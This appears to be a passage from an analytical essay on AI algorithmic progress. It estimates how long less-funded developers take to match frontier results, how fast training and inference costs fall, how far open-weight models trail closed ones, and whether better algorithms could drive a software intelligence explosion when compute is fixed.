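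The argument also assumes that these newcomers find the substitute that needs less compute. Sometimes an outsider does, as Wu did in Go, but the original developers can find it too. Zoph and Le helped write the paper by Pham and colleagues that cut architecture search to one GPU, and OpenAI retrained its Dota program with a fifth of the compute. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance, and gives this as one reason open models threaten frontier developers less than it appears. Leading developers know the expensive method best and save the most by improving it, so a substitute can arrive long before hardware prices have fallen much, and the leaders may keep it to themselves.

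A compute-intensive technique stays valuable as long as people want better results than it first produced. If an algorithmic saving also works in larger runs, a developer can keep the same budget and get a better result. That is why developers still pre-train language models, even though matching GPT-2 has become cheap.

### A formula for the wait

Suppose a result costs K times what a follower can afford today. Each year hardware price-performance improves by a factor h, better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor s, and the follower's budget grows by a factor b. The follower can afford the result after t years, when

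(h × s × b)^t = K, so t = ln K / ln(h × s × b),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The table assumes a fixed budget (b = 1) and h = 1.4. Chip price-performance improved at that rate between 2006 and 2021, doubling about every two years. The recent rate is slightly higher.

| Algorithmic progress per year (s) | Wait if K = 10 | Wait if K = 100 | Wait if K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 27.4 years |
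| 1.3 | 3.8 years | 7.7 years | 15.4 years |
| 3 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |

A follower with 1/10,000 of the compute it needs waits only twice as long as one with 1/100. The rate of algorithmic progress affects the wait more than the size of the shortfall does, and it is the least certain number in the formula.

These waits are for one fixed result. The wait for the leaders' newest result grows if their spending rises faster than the follower's. Epoch AI currently estimates that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5× a year, so for a follower with a fixed budget, K is 3.5 times larger for each year's best model than for the previous year's. With s = 3, this lengthens the wait by ln 3.5 / ln 4.2, or about 0.87 years, every year. A group that waits 3.2 years for this year's best result would wait 4.1 years for next year's. With s = 1.3,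 the wait lengthens by more than two years every year.

The formula also assumes that the follower can use every improvement as soon as somebody makes it, which may not be true. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If leaders keep their best methods secret, s is lower for a follower than for the field as a whole.

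If the law limits the number of operations used to train a model, cheaper chips and bigger budgets don't help, so the wait depends only on algorithmic progress and is ln K / ln s years. If a dangerous model takes 100 times the permitted compute today, better algorithms would bring it under the limit in 4.2 years at s = 3, and in nearly 18 years at s = 1.3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties in checking that countries comply with such agreements.

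### Which rate applies to a small developer

The common estimate of algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, describes the frontier, where training runs were growing at the same time. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that progress came from the Transformer's growing lead over older networks as runs got larger. That growing lead doesn't help someone waiting for a fixed result to need less compute. The leader already used a Transformer to get the result, and a Transformer will save no more on a run of that size next year than it does now, so only new ideas can reduce the compute needed.

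Estimates that exclude the switch to Transformers and control for data range from about 1.2× to 1.6× a year, so s = 1.3 is a reasonable guess for a small developer who can't count on better data. If public data also improves, Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57× a year gives a wait of just under six years for K = 100.

Scale dependence can also help a follower. If a new technique saves a larger share of compute at larger scales, the saving on reproducing an old result depends on the size of the original run. In the earlier worked example, a method that saved nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP saved 90 percent at 10²⁵, so it would help a follower reproduce the result of a very large run more than that of a small one. But the follower may depend on a richer developer to find and publish the technique.

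Past training costs provide a check that doesn't require estimating h and s separately, because they reflect both. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 3.8× a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2× a year. The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen by 2.5× a year. At these rates, a follower with a hundredth of the necessary money would have to wait between three and a half and five years.

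That is closer to the estimate for s = 3 than for s = 1.3. But people tend to calculate such figures for famous results that have become much easier to reproduce, and all three include gains from better data or from tuning to a known target. For a less popular result, five years seems a safer guess than three.

### The price of running a model

Studies of what customers pay for answers find much faster rates. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. On average, that cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

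Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of matching a given level of AI performance fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competitors catch up.

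Their main example comes from that early, fast period. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. That 725-fold fall in cost is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, so it is not typical of the whole study.

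Because the decline in prices slows, assuming a constant rate gives the wrong waiting times. At a steady 13-fold a year, a hundredfold fall takes 1.8 years and a 10,000-fold fall takes 3.6. If the annual rate instead slows evenly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the hundredfold fall takes only about 1.4 years, but the 10,000-fold fall takes 4.2. Prices also fall in jumps. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

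The 13-fold rate is not a reliable measure of technical progress, for several reasons. Prices include the seller's margin, which can shrink, or turn negative if investors cover the losses, as the reader Nils Lehr objected in a comment below the summary. Developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks. The study also follows the cheapest model at each level, which ordinary customers may not be using.

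In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) gets a far lower rate from a different kind of index, which uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to estimate how the price of a given level of capability changed across the whole market. From 2025 to 2026, that price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price per token. Excluding benchmarks that might have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6.

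The two studies probably differ mainly because they follow different buyers. Someone who always switches to the cheapest adequate model can save far more than the market average. The 13-fold rate describes what such a buyer could save, while Zhu's is closer to what happened to prices in general. Longer answers are unlikely to explain the difference, since Roodman's figures cover the whole cost of a question, including the extra tokens.

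Neither measures training cost. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on far more text than would otherwise be efficient. The price of an answer then falls, while the training run costs as much as before or more. Using 13 in place of h × s in the formula would therefore be a mistake for someone who wants to train a model, but 13 is a reasonable upper estimate for a customer who only wants answers.

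When a model reasons at length, the user pays for the extra computation with every question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given capability falls so fast. If so, an advantage that a customer buys with long reasoning probably disappears sooner than one that a developer buys with a large training run.

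### How far open models trail

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. The delay between the best closed models and comparable open-weight ones therefore shows how long only a few companies control a capability.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models had been between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind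 at release.

Measuring the delay on the day an open model is released understates the usual delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the delay grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open model appeared. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give somewhat longer delays:

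| Source | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of tasks that models can complete, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* | Cybersecurity skills of two models released in 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
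| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The delay may be shrinking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity through most of 2025. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla does not predict this, and instead describes a gap that reopens with each round of releases.

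The choice of threshold can change the estimated lag by months. In the comments on *How far behind are open models*, a reader worked out that DeepSeek V4-Pro was either five months or eight to nine months behind, depending on which closed models counted as its equals.

These delays are far shorter than the waits in the formula because the developers of the best open models are well funded. With h × s = 4.2, a delay of three to seven months corresponds to a budget only 1.4 to 2.3 times too small. Even with s = 10, the budget could be at most about five times too small. Unless followers have other help, a steady delay also requires their budgets to grow about as fast as the leaders', which Amazon can manage but a university cannot. The open-weight delay is therefore mostly the time one group of well-funded developers takes to catch up with another, and everyone else benefits only because the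 group catching up gives away its models.

Running the released model can still be expensive. Raschka's list links to a version of Ergo with over a trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Epoch AI also compared the frontier with the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card, and in 2025 found that they trailed by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA and a ranking based on users' preferences. Training these small models still costs money, but their users can get last year's frontier performance, at least on those measures, for the price of a gaming PC.

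### Distillation and copying

A follower who can skip part of the leader's spending doesn't have to wait for costs to fall by the whole factor K. If a shortcut makes the result d times cheaper, the wait becomes

t = ln(K/d) / ln(h × s × b).

One such shortcut is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's output. Ordinary text shows only which word came next. The larger model can supply its probability for every possible next word, or a complete worked answer to any question the developer chooses, so the smaller model learns more from each example. DistilBERT's saving in training compute corresponds to a d of about 33. That would reduce a gap of K = 100 to about 3 and cut the wait from 3.2 years to about nine months at s = 3, or from 7.7 years to 1.8 years at s = 1.3.

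That example makes distillation look a little better than it is, because DistilBERT's developers had the teacher's weights. A follower who can only buy a competitor's written answers gets less information. Epoch AI says distillation mostly spreads an existing level of performance and does little to raise the highest level.

A follower who copies a published method still does the full training run but skips the failed experiments that came before it. Judging by OpenAI's second Dota run, d could be about 5 here, which would cut the wait from 3.2 years to 2.1. Unlike distillation, a published method can also help the leaders. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 matched or beat Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI expects the main ideas behind V3, including a more compact form of attention and better ways of dividing work among experts, to improve much larger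 models too.

Methods also spread without publication. Pilz and colleagues mention leaks, independent rediscovery and, above all, employees who change companies. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the training cost completely. A customer who pays to use the model over the internet also avoids that cost, but the developer can restrict or withdraw access.

Scher's estimates of catch-up progress probably include some of these shortcuts already, so using them and also dividing K by d would count those shortcuts twice. With Scher's median of s = 16, the wait for K = 100 is about a year and a half. In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Scher also acknowledges that some of the lines are probably too steep. For example, Grok 3 is the starting point for one level of performance only because nobody has a good estimate of the compute behind o1, which reached that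 level first and may have used less.

### Which kind of shelf life each figure measures

| Figure | Time | What has become possible | Sense of shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, K = 100, s from 3 to 1.3 | 3.2 to 7.7 years | A follower on a fixed budget can train a model to the same result | Few can afford it (training) |
| Past training costs, K = 100 | 3.5 to 5 years | The same | Few can afford it (training) |
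| Roodman's price study | 1.8 years for a hundredfold fall | A customer can buy equally good answers for a hundredth of the price | No cheaper method matches it (running) |
| Open-weight delay | 3 to 7 months | Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify a comparable model | Few can afford it (without training it) |
| Consumer-hardware delay | Up to a year | Anyone with a good home computer can do so | Few can afford it (running at home) |

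These figures all track a level of performance, not how long leading developers keep using a technique, and a follower often reaches that level by adopting the leader's technique. DeepSeek-R1 caught up with earlier reasoning models after 130 days because DeepSeek had also trained it to reason. OpenAI lost some exclusivity, but reasoning training became more widely used. A short delay can therefore be evidence that a technique is valuable, which is nearly the opposite of what the overtaking argument requires.

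No one seems to have measured the most relevant cost either, which is the cost, year by year, of the cheapest training run that reaches a fixed and fairly recent level of capability without help from a stronger model. Developers disclose too little for outsiders to calculate it, so the estimate of three to eight years for a poor follower still rests on old results such as GPT-2 and on disputed values of s.

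### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz and colleagues make the main argument against the idea that efficiency erodes the leaders' advantage. They describe two effects of an improvement in efficiency. Under the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance. Leaders can therefore use the same improvement to move beyond their old results while followers catch up to them.

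Suppose a leader has 100 times a follower's budget, and reducible loss follows a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.05. If the follower's reducible loss is 1.00, the leader's is 0.79. Once a dollar buys 100 times as much effective compute, the follower's loss falls to 0.79 and the leader's to 0.63. The leader's loss is still 21 percent lower, but the absolute gap has shrunk from 0.21 to 0.16, an example of what Pilz and colleagues call diminishing returns.

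How much a gap in loss matters depends on the task. If performance has a ceiling, the leaders stop improving when they reach it, and the followers catch up. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so using more compute no longer gives a noticeable advantage. The ceiling can also be practical. A device that has to recognise only a few spoken commands doesn't get more useful if its model also learns rare words.

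Other tasks have a threshold below which a model is nearly useless. Language models had to be able to write coherent sentences before anyone could build a chatbot with them. The leaders pass such a threshold first and may have the market to themselves for a while. In direct competition, such as financial trading, a lead can stay very profitable even when it is tiny.

The example above assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. In reality, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some methods secret, both of which widen the gap. A company can also keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for instance because its model is built into software they already use.

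Recent experience with open models fits this account fairly well. The newsletter Interconnects describes how costs fall enormously once an open model can do a task, while closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks". Many customers still pay for the best model even though last year's performance is nearly free.

The two effects also matter for safety. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter most dangerous capabilities first and smaller ones to acquire them later. Defences can be prepared during that delay, for example by using the stronger model to find and fix software flaws. On the figures above, the delay could be several years if others have to train their own model on a small budget, but only a few months if a large company releases the weights of a comparable model.

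### Whether efficiency reduces spending on compute

Epoch AI argues that algorithmic progress is more likely to raise spending on compute than to reduce it, for two reasons. Better algorithms make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a better model. They also make AI cheaper relative to other ways of getting work done, including paying people, so businesses use more of it. Epoch AI made this argument in an essay around the time DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3, when many commentators expected developers to buy less compute because they needed less for each result.

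People often call this the Jevons paradox, after the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Epoch AI is wary of the comparison. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, but in water markets it has often increased total use, so the outcome depends on the market.

The relevant quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods when relative prices change. If it has a constant value σ, spending on AI relative to spending on everything else is proportional to

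p^(1 − σ),

where p is the relative price of AI. Suppose that price falls tenfold. If σ is 1.5, relative spending on AI rises about threefold, and if σ is 0.5, it falls to about a third.

The history of computing provides evidence for both outcomes. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the US economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. The share declined after the dot-com crash, although computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI puts spending on all computing hardware at about 0.6 percent. One possible reason for the decline is that most people already had the devices they wanted and had little use for, say, a second phone.

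Epoch AI thinks AI could avoid this kind of saturation because it may be able to replace human labour, which accounts for about 60 percent of the economy. If businesses eventually spent as much on compute as they now spend on wages, compute spending would rise a hundredfold even without economic growth. This argument depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace workers. If AI stopped improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot, cheaper chatbots would soon satisfy demand, and further efficiency gains would reduce spending.

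So far spending has risen along with efficiency, and it had grown more than a thousandfold by the time Epoch AI wrote the essay. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at 3× a year, slower than Anthropic's. The earlier growth does not directly contradict the view that efficiency lowers spending, although Epoch AI says it does. Investors' expectations could have driven both the spending and the research on better algorithms, and nobody knows how much developers would have spent if algorithms had not improved. The figures do rule out the simple prediction people made about DeepSeek, that developers who can do more with less compute will soon buy less of it.

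## Whether algorithms keep improving if compute stops growing

Nearly all the rates of algorithmic progress described so far come from years when compute was growing several-fold a year. If that growth stopped, algorithms might improve more slowly for two reasons. The advantage of scale-dependent techniques over older ones would stop growing, because it depends on the size of training runs. Researchers would also have a fixed amount of compute for experiments, which they need to find new techniques and check that they work.

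Experiments use far more compute than final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and similar estimates for Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, broadly defined as any training that did not directly produce a released model.

### How much compute it took to find today's techniques

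Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two models with public weights, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it and, where possible, recorded the combined speed of the chips.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the original paper |
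|---|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary embeddings | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used one machine with eight GPUs. Barnett's estimate of the paper's total compute is about five times OpenAI's earlier estimate, probably because Barnett's includes every model in the paper.

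Nine of the 36 innovations took hardly any computing operations to develop. Most of these nine rearrange the same arithmetic so that it runs faster. Because the results are mathematically identical, researchers can check such a method without training a whole model. But some of the nine needed a lot of hardware. For example, one method of dividing a model among chips was tested on the equivalent of about 480 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

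Compute use among the other 27 grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). That is faster than chips were getting cheaper, so research budgets must have grown too.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. A limit of either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

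But all eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2's training run, compared with only two of the 15 from before 2022. If the trend continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, excluding those that take almost none. Barnett accepts that a limit near that level might slow progress, although that is still 10 to 100 times less than developers used for frontier models in 2025.

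These figures show how much compute researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. With less, they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. On the other hand, the figures leave out failed experiments and most later checks that an innovation still helps in large models. They also leave out post-training and everything that closed developers keep secret.

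### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

If AI systems did the research, a developer could have far more researchers without more chips for experiments. The benefit would depend on how well careful thought can replace trial and error.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and research labour L into a single measure of effort:

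effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so that effort is also 1. If labour rises a hundredfold and compute stays the same, effort rises about 30-fold when σ is 2 but only 1.98-fold when σ is 0.5. In the second case effort can never more than double, however many researchers there are.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs will choose a ratio of compute to labour that satisfies

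ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour seems able to replace compute quite easily.

But an experiment on a frontier-sized model takes more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which researchers need near-frontier experiments. The number of these experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. They became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as if they had no alternative. This version gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable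 from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless they also get more experiments.

The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess the most important number. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But the estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year suggests that research compute was nine times training compute. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that a changing ratio could make their second estimate badly wrong.

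The first estimate isn't very stable either. When they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but σ had moved from above 1 to below 1, where a fixed supply of compute caps research effort.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that developers randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

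A small test of an AI agent as a researcher had discouraging results. METR paid for the agent to speed up the training of the NanoGPT model, and counted the cost of both the agent's own computation and its experiments. The agent found some improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. People cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agent's result comes from a single run on one narrow problem, so it is weak evidence of what better agents could do.

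### Josephson and Davidson on small experiments

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An AI system doing research on a fixed supply of chips would therefore have trouble finding more of them. Josephson, who worked with Sanderson and colleagues on their attempt to sort advances by scale dependence, estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

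One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so it seemed to offer little, but it became important once models were much larger. It is a good example of a technique whose value depends on scale. It is a weaker example of a technique that needs large experiments, because simple arithmetic could have predicted the memory saving and only the effect on a large model's quality required a test.

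Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. According to Josephson, Davidson adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though developers can run fewer experiments at frontier scale. Josephson calls this a fair point but replies that leading developers now run their "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects and far more than most outsiders have.

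Barnett's list supports both. The Transformer is by far the largest scale-dependent advance, and its inventors found it with eight GPUs. They could see it was better, but not how much better it would become. Gundlach and colleagues later measured its growing lead over LSTMs in tiny models. But the error in Kaplan's rule hardly mattered at small scale, and the work that corrected it used more than 2,000 times as much compute as the Transformer paper.

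Small experiments also make some bad ideas look promising. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers with little compute may therefore find it easier to come up with promising ideas than to rule out the bad ones.

If the supply of chips were fixed and the largest training run stayed the same size, researchers would no longer have to predict how a technique behaves at a scale nobody has tried. They could test it at full size, though only a few times a year, since each test would take as much compute as training a frontier model. Better extrapolation from small runs would let them save the full-size tests for the best candidates. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, skill at extrapolation multiplies the number of useful experiments. A constant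 multiplier doesn't change their conclusions, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating could loosen the limit.

### The returns to research

People care about fixed compute mainly because of the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would take over AI research and find better algorithms while using roughly the same chips. Those algorithms would make the systems more capable or reduce the compute needed to run them, which would speed up the research again. This loop accelerates only if better algorithms add to research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

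A standard model from the economics of growth, used by Tadepalli and others, makes this precise:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. β is positive, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If A and R both grow at steady rates, then λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, r, is therefore

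r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R,

with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of research effort.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers to run. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

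This calculation assumes that experiments never become a bottleneck. If compute and labour are poor substitutes, fixed compute limits total research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible, since it would mean human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

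Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli has collected its estimate of r and several others:

| What the estimate is based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
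| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields (Forethought) | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the estimates do not show whether an explosion is possible. Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over a growing share of research tasks fast enough to keep the tasks that still need people from slowing overall progress. In simulations that draw each input from a plausible range, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

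### The argument from scale dependence

The result therefore depends heavily on a rate that people measured while compute was growing. This leads to an argument against a software intelligence explosion:

1. An explosion requires r to be above some threshold, which is 1 in the simple model.
2. Researchers estimate r from past algorithmic progress.
3. Training compute was growing at the time, and this growth increased the measured gains from scale-dependent techniques.
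4. During a software intelligence explosion, training compute would be nearly fixed.
5. Past rates therefore overstate r.

The fourth premise is true almost by definition, and any serious disagreement is about the size of the error, not its direction. Tadepalli estimates that research labour at leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency also has to improve 2.4-fold a year for r to reach 1. Anson Ho's guess of 10-fold for all stages of training would give an r of 2.7. Patel and Han measured 1.57-fold for recipes and data at a fixed small scale, which would give an r of 0.5. The 0.5 figure is rough because it combines progress in public methods with staffing at private companies, but the choice of rate can clearly determine whether r reaches 1.

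Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small. Its size depends on how much compute grows between when a technique is discovered and when its gain is measured. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers.

A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new one with better algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company works out from its scaling curve that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The gain from better algorithms at the new scale is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

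To find the gain at the old scale, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, so the gain is 2.5. This is the relevant gain for an explosion, because the company would have no extra compute for its new algorithms.

On a logarithmic scale, replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. Davidson guesses that companies compare their algorithms every few months, so compute has little time to grow between comparisons. He concludes that scale dependence probably wouldn't slow an explosion significantly.

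The correction method is convincing, but the conclusion is less so. A reduction of a quarter would turn an r of 1.3 into about 1, and this matters a great deal because most estimates are close to the threshold. The reply also applies to measurements made inside companies, which outsiders can't see. Published estimates of r for language models have often relied on the rate that Ho and colleagues fitted to models from 2012 to 2023, a period that includes the switch to Transformers and an enormous increase in compute.

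Davidson's second calculation corrects only for the use of new algorithms at a larger scale. The company still discovered those algorithms while its experiment compute was growing, and it might have found fewer with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson wants companies to publish both kinds of measurement, which would at least replace the made-up numbers with real ones.

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho weighs two corrections with opposite effects. Many analyses used a rate of 3× a year for software progress, and replacing it with 10× would roughly double r if research effort grew at the same rate. But almost none allowed for gains that came from larger training runs. On balance, Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, but still possible, because AI researchers might find techniques that help greatly at a fixed scale, or make better training data, such as simulated tasks for reinforcement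 learning. Ho suspects such techniques are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already.

Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes a new set of techniques worth using, the techniques available at 10³² FLOP may be very different from those at 10²⁷. If an explosion began after another large increase in compute, there might be many more techniques left to discover. But the new set could also be small, so this is more a reason for uncertainty than a reason to expect an explosion.

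### When better algorithms have no compute to work with

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether the self-improvement loop is already sustaining itself. It sets r to 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. For the loop to sustain itself, that 6.5-point rise must also increase research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15 percent per point.

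Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after a 16-point rise between two Claude models. That is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and according to the paper, fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But the effect of each point seems to be growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

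This calculation assumes that an improvement in algorithms raises capability as much as an equal increase in compute would. In the paper's notation,

C = A × T,

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An appendix compares this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T.

In this model, better algorithms (A) help only until A reaches the level of compute (T). Suppose T is 100 and A is 50, so capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms. If T then also rises to 1,000, capability increases to 1,000,000.

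As long as A stays below T, the two equations give the same results, so we can't tell which is right from data collected while compute grew at least as fast as algorithms improved. If compute stopped growing, automated researchers could keep raising capability indefinitely under the first equation, but under the second, capability would stop at T² however good the algorithms became.

The second equation is meant as an extreme case. The appendix also gives a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Researchers may have developed techniques that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute. If they had expected a fixed amount, they would have had little reason to look for such techniques and no way to test them, and they might have looked for better ways to use small runs instead. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this tendency to invent what circumstances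 reward.

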